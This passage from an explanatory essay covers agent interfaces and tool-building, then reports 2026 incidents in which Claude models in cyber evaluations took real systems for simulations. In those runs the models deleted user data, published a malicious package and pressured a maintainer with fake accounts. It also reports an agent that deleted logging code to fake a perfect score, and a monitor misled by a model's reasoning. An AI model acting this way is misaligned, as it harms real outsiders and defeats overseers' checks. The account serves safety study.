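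*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should go further and redesign software so that agents can call it directly. On this view, interfaces like SWE-agent's are a temporary measure for software designed for people. Direct calls would avoid blurred screenshots and misplaced clicks, but the software's developers would choose which functions to offer. An agent limited to these functions could not use one that the developers left out, even if a person could find it on the screen.

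A text interface also makes it easy to add new tools. Pierce and Kuipers' agent had to compare an unfamiliar signal with other signals over thousands of readings. A language model agent connected to a humidity meter receives a line such as "bathroom humidity: 85%". The model's tokens stay the same, and it already has the concept of humidity from its training text. But the agent depends on the description being right. If somebody has labelled the hall meter as the bathroom meter, the agent will have to discover the mistake from the readings.

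### Agents that write their own tools

An agent that can run code can write its own tools instead of relying on a developer to add them. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) starts with only a shell. Its instructions encourage the model to consider, as it works, whether a new tool would help, and to write one if so. For one task, it wrote a program that reads MARC files, which store library catalogue records, and prints their contents as readable text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 75.4% of SWE-bench Verified, about five percentage points more than mini-SWE-agent with the same model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it solved 45.8%.

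These tools last for one task. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that makes lasting changes to its harness. It keeps an archive of coding agents whose language models stay fixed. In each round, it picks agents from the archive and has them modify their own code. It then tests the new versions on programming problems and adds those that still work to the archive. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

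Some of the improvements resembled what Yang and colleagues had designed by hand, such as the ability to view part of a file or replace a particular piece of text without rewriting the rest. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from the code around it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose which agents to modify or which to keep. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The designers still have to supply some measure of success, as Layzell did for his circuits, and an agent that edits its own code may interfere with that measure. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers tried to stop agents from reporting tests they had never run, using special markers in the agents' logs to detect the false reports. One agent got a perfect score by removing the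 code that logged the markers, without solving the problem. The thermometer in the robot's warm hand was a hypothetical example of the same kind of interference.

### What the agent still cannot change

An agent can use a program to recover much of the information that tokens hide. If it is unsure how many r's "strawberry" has, it can run `"strawberry".count("r")` and read the answer, 3. The program is a prosthesis, in Cariani's sense, that the agent built for itself.

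The program still needs the right input. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool call, both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. A counting program given a faulty copy would count the items in that copy rather than those in the original message. If the harness saves the original message as a file, the program can read the file and avoid copying errors. If the harness passes on the message only as tokens, the agent has to copy it. An agent that can edit its harness might make it save the file, if the agent's permissions cover the part of the software that receives messages.

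In the damp bathroom, too, an agent could average thousands of raw thermometer readings to look for the slight effect of damp air, but the thermometer's own circuit may erase that effect if it rounds each reading to a whole degree. The agent could look up the weather if it had a network connection, and order a humidity meter if it had a way to pay, though somebody would probably have to install the meter.

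These limits depend heavily on what people have connected to the agent. An agent with a shell, a browser and a budget can extend its interface in ways that nobody specified in advance, and it can ask people to do what it cannot. An agent that uses the same language model but is confined to a computer with no network or microphone cannot write a program that detects a knock at the door.

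## Models told that the real internet was a simulation

In 2026, several Claude models had internet access, but Anthropic had told them they did not. They began with a false description of their own interface and then received evidence against it for hours.

### Four incidents

The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company had built the tests around fictional organisations. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

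On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August, the company found a fourth, from January, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. On 9 September, it reported that the wider search had found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

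Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. It had failed to find the flag on the fictional company's machine when it came across a real company with nearly the same name. Its written reasoning mentioned a real website with real users, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site. It then copied and deleted user data. It made the same mistake in four runs and did not stop in any of them.

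Claude Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was on the real internet, but then argued itself out of it. It was planning to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. When it met the site's protection against bots, it noted that this "smells like the REAL internet" and wrote that publishing there would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it did not recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, and it thought a date in 2026 showed that the scene was staged. The authorities and the date were both genuine. A model's training data ends before people use it, so an unexpectedly late date is normal in real use. The model later published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

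After its target shut down, an internal research model ran tests to find out whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. It broke into a real company's system, but later recognised the company's name, declared it out of scope and ended the attack.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command to do so did not work. It then attacked an outsider's machine that it took to be part of the exercise, and while doing so tried seven more times to give up. It never described its surroundings as simulated.

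### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had given the models a false belief, and they had acted on it, "arguably reasonably". Test ranges often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a model has left the test. Anthropic did criticise how far Mythos 5 had gone. It also noted, cautiously, that only the newest of the three models stopped.

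A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a preliminary diagnosis of two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but still said that the test set-up had contributed. The September assessment kept both diagnoses and renamed the first biased reasoning. Anthropic also regretted making such strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs, because they were based on Claude's own statements about those beliefs.

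Several experiments led to the change. In one, researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as signs of the real internet. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% for the period when it was testing its surroundings.

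This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet, and the 1% counts only remarks that Mythos 5 made without being asked. A second experiment avoids both problems. The researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and edited the evidence to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of them. In one replay, it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

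The researchers also paused the run at various points to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged this possibility in 13% of its answers. The figure rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, although this description gave the model no evidence about whether the internet was real.

Other replays weakened the encouraging comparison between older and newer models. When replayed from the point where it had originally stopped its attack, the internal research model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but it might have continued much longer if the chances were not independent.

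Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this did not change its behaviour. But when the researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the model engaged with the system in 23% of replays, down from about 69%. When they asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

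Evidence from the models' internal activity is weaker. A tool that translates that activity into text gave some sign of "this is real" at 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning. Such tools can produce false output, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive.

Anthropic ran all these experiments itself. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an initial eight weeks. A search in early December found no METR report on the four incidents. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a related document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they relied solely on that document and did not investigate the incidents.

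### How much a strong prior excuses

A model told it has no internet access should need strong evidence to conclude otherwise. Training may strengthen this assumption. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has read the prompt and has good reason to think a simulation is 1,000 times as likely as the real internet. It then finds a realistic website. The chance of finding such a site is 0.9 on the real internet and 0.6 in a good test range, so each one shifts the odds toward the real internet by a factor of only 1.5. Later it finds a working payment service, which is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a test range. Winning the flag earns 1 point, and attacking a real outsider loses 200.

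| Evidence so far | Odds of simulated to real | Chance that it is real | Expected cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Four realistic sites | 198 to 1 | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Ten realistic sites | 17 to 1 | 5.5% | 11 |
| Ten sites and the payment service | 1 to 6 | 85% | 170 |

Given its prior, the model would be right to think it is probably in a simulation even after ten realistic sites. But it should have stopped attacking after four, when the expected harm reached the value of the flag.

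Mythos 5 made a similar mistake. When the researchers paused it early in its run and asked how likely the target was to be real, it said 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. With the costs in the table, even a 1% chance would make the expected cost of an attack twice the value of the flag.

The ten sites might not be independent evidence, because a complete replica of the internet would contain all of them. But someone would have had to build that replica for a single test, so the replica hypothesis should start with a very low probability. It resembles the patched classical program on AIXI's list, which can explain every anomaly but loses weight with each patch.

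A strong prior also can't explain why Mythos 5's answers moved in the wrong direction. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. Yet most of the evidence it had gathered in between suggested that it was on the real internet. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors.

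The answers changed again after the software condensed the model's overlong history for the second time. The share of answers acknowledging real impact jumped to about 40%, although the internet had been real throughout. The model's record of its own actions seems to have influenced its answers more than the evidence did.

### The right hypothesis was available

Mythos 5 could represent the possibility that it was on the real internet, had evidence that it was, and had written that an attack there would be wrong. Its ontology was adequate, but its frame, the assumption about what situation it was in, was false. This differs from the case of a learner that considers only coin biases of 0.5 and 0.9 and so can't arrive at 0.7, and from that of the household robot, which gets no reading that separates damp air from dry.

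A single sentence could correct the frame. When the researchers added a line to one replay saying that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The internal research model stopped in every replay in which the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Neither model needed a new concept or sensor. (Real systems rarely announce that they are real, though, and a simulation could display the same line.)

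A false premise can also mislead a second model. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When the monitor saw the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

### Telling tests from real use

Models can often recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave them 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 said it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, though both could tell tests from real use when asked.

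In the 2026 incidents, models mistook real use for a test and behaved worse. Researchers usually worry that a model will notice a test and behave better than it would in real use. Needham's measure does not rule out the mistake seen in 2026, because it only shows how well a model ranks cases. A model could rank every case correctly and still call all of them tests if it needs a lot of evidence before it calls something real.

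The error can also occur when the network is correctly configured. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

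*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of that test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. Models from other providers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

Anthropic built simulations in which the only way to get the flag was to go outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The newer models caused severe harm only when they said their surroundings were fake. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to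 provoke bad behaviour.

A model in one of these simulations is necessarily right if it says its surroundings are simulated. The simulations can therefore show what a model does once it believes this, but they are a poor test of whether it would believe the same about the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the model's actions with its own answers. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, which is a fault even if those people don't exist.

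### Prompts that survive a false claim

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not the model has access, whereas a false claim leaves the model to work out its actual situation.

Instructions can become less effective during a long task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

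Models also need a way to give up, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked. In another set of replays, the researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending the task if its environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. The model ended the task within four steps of discovering that its target was gone every time.
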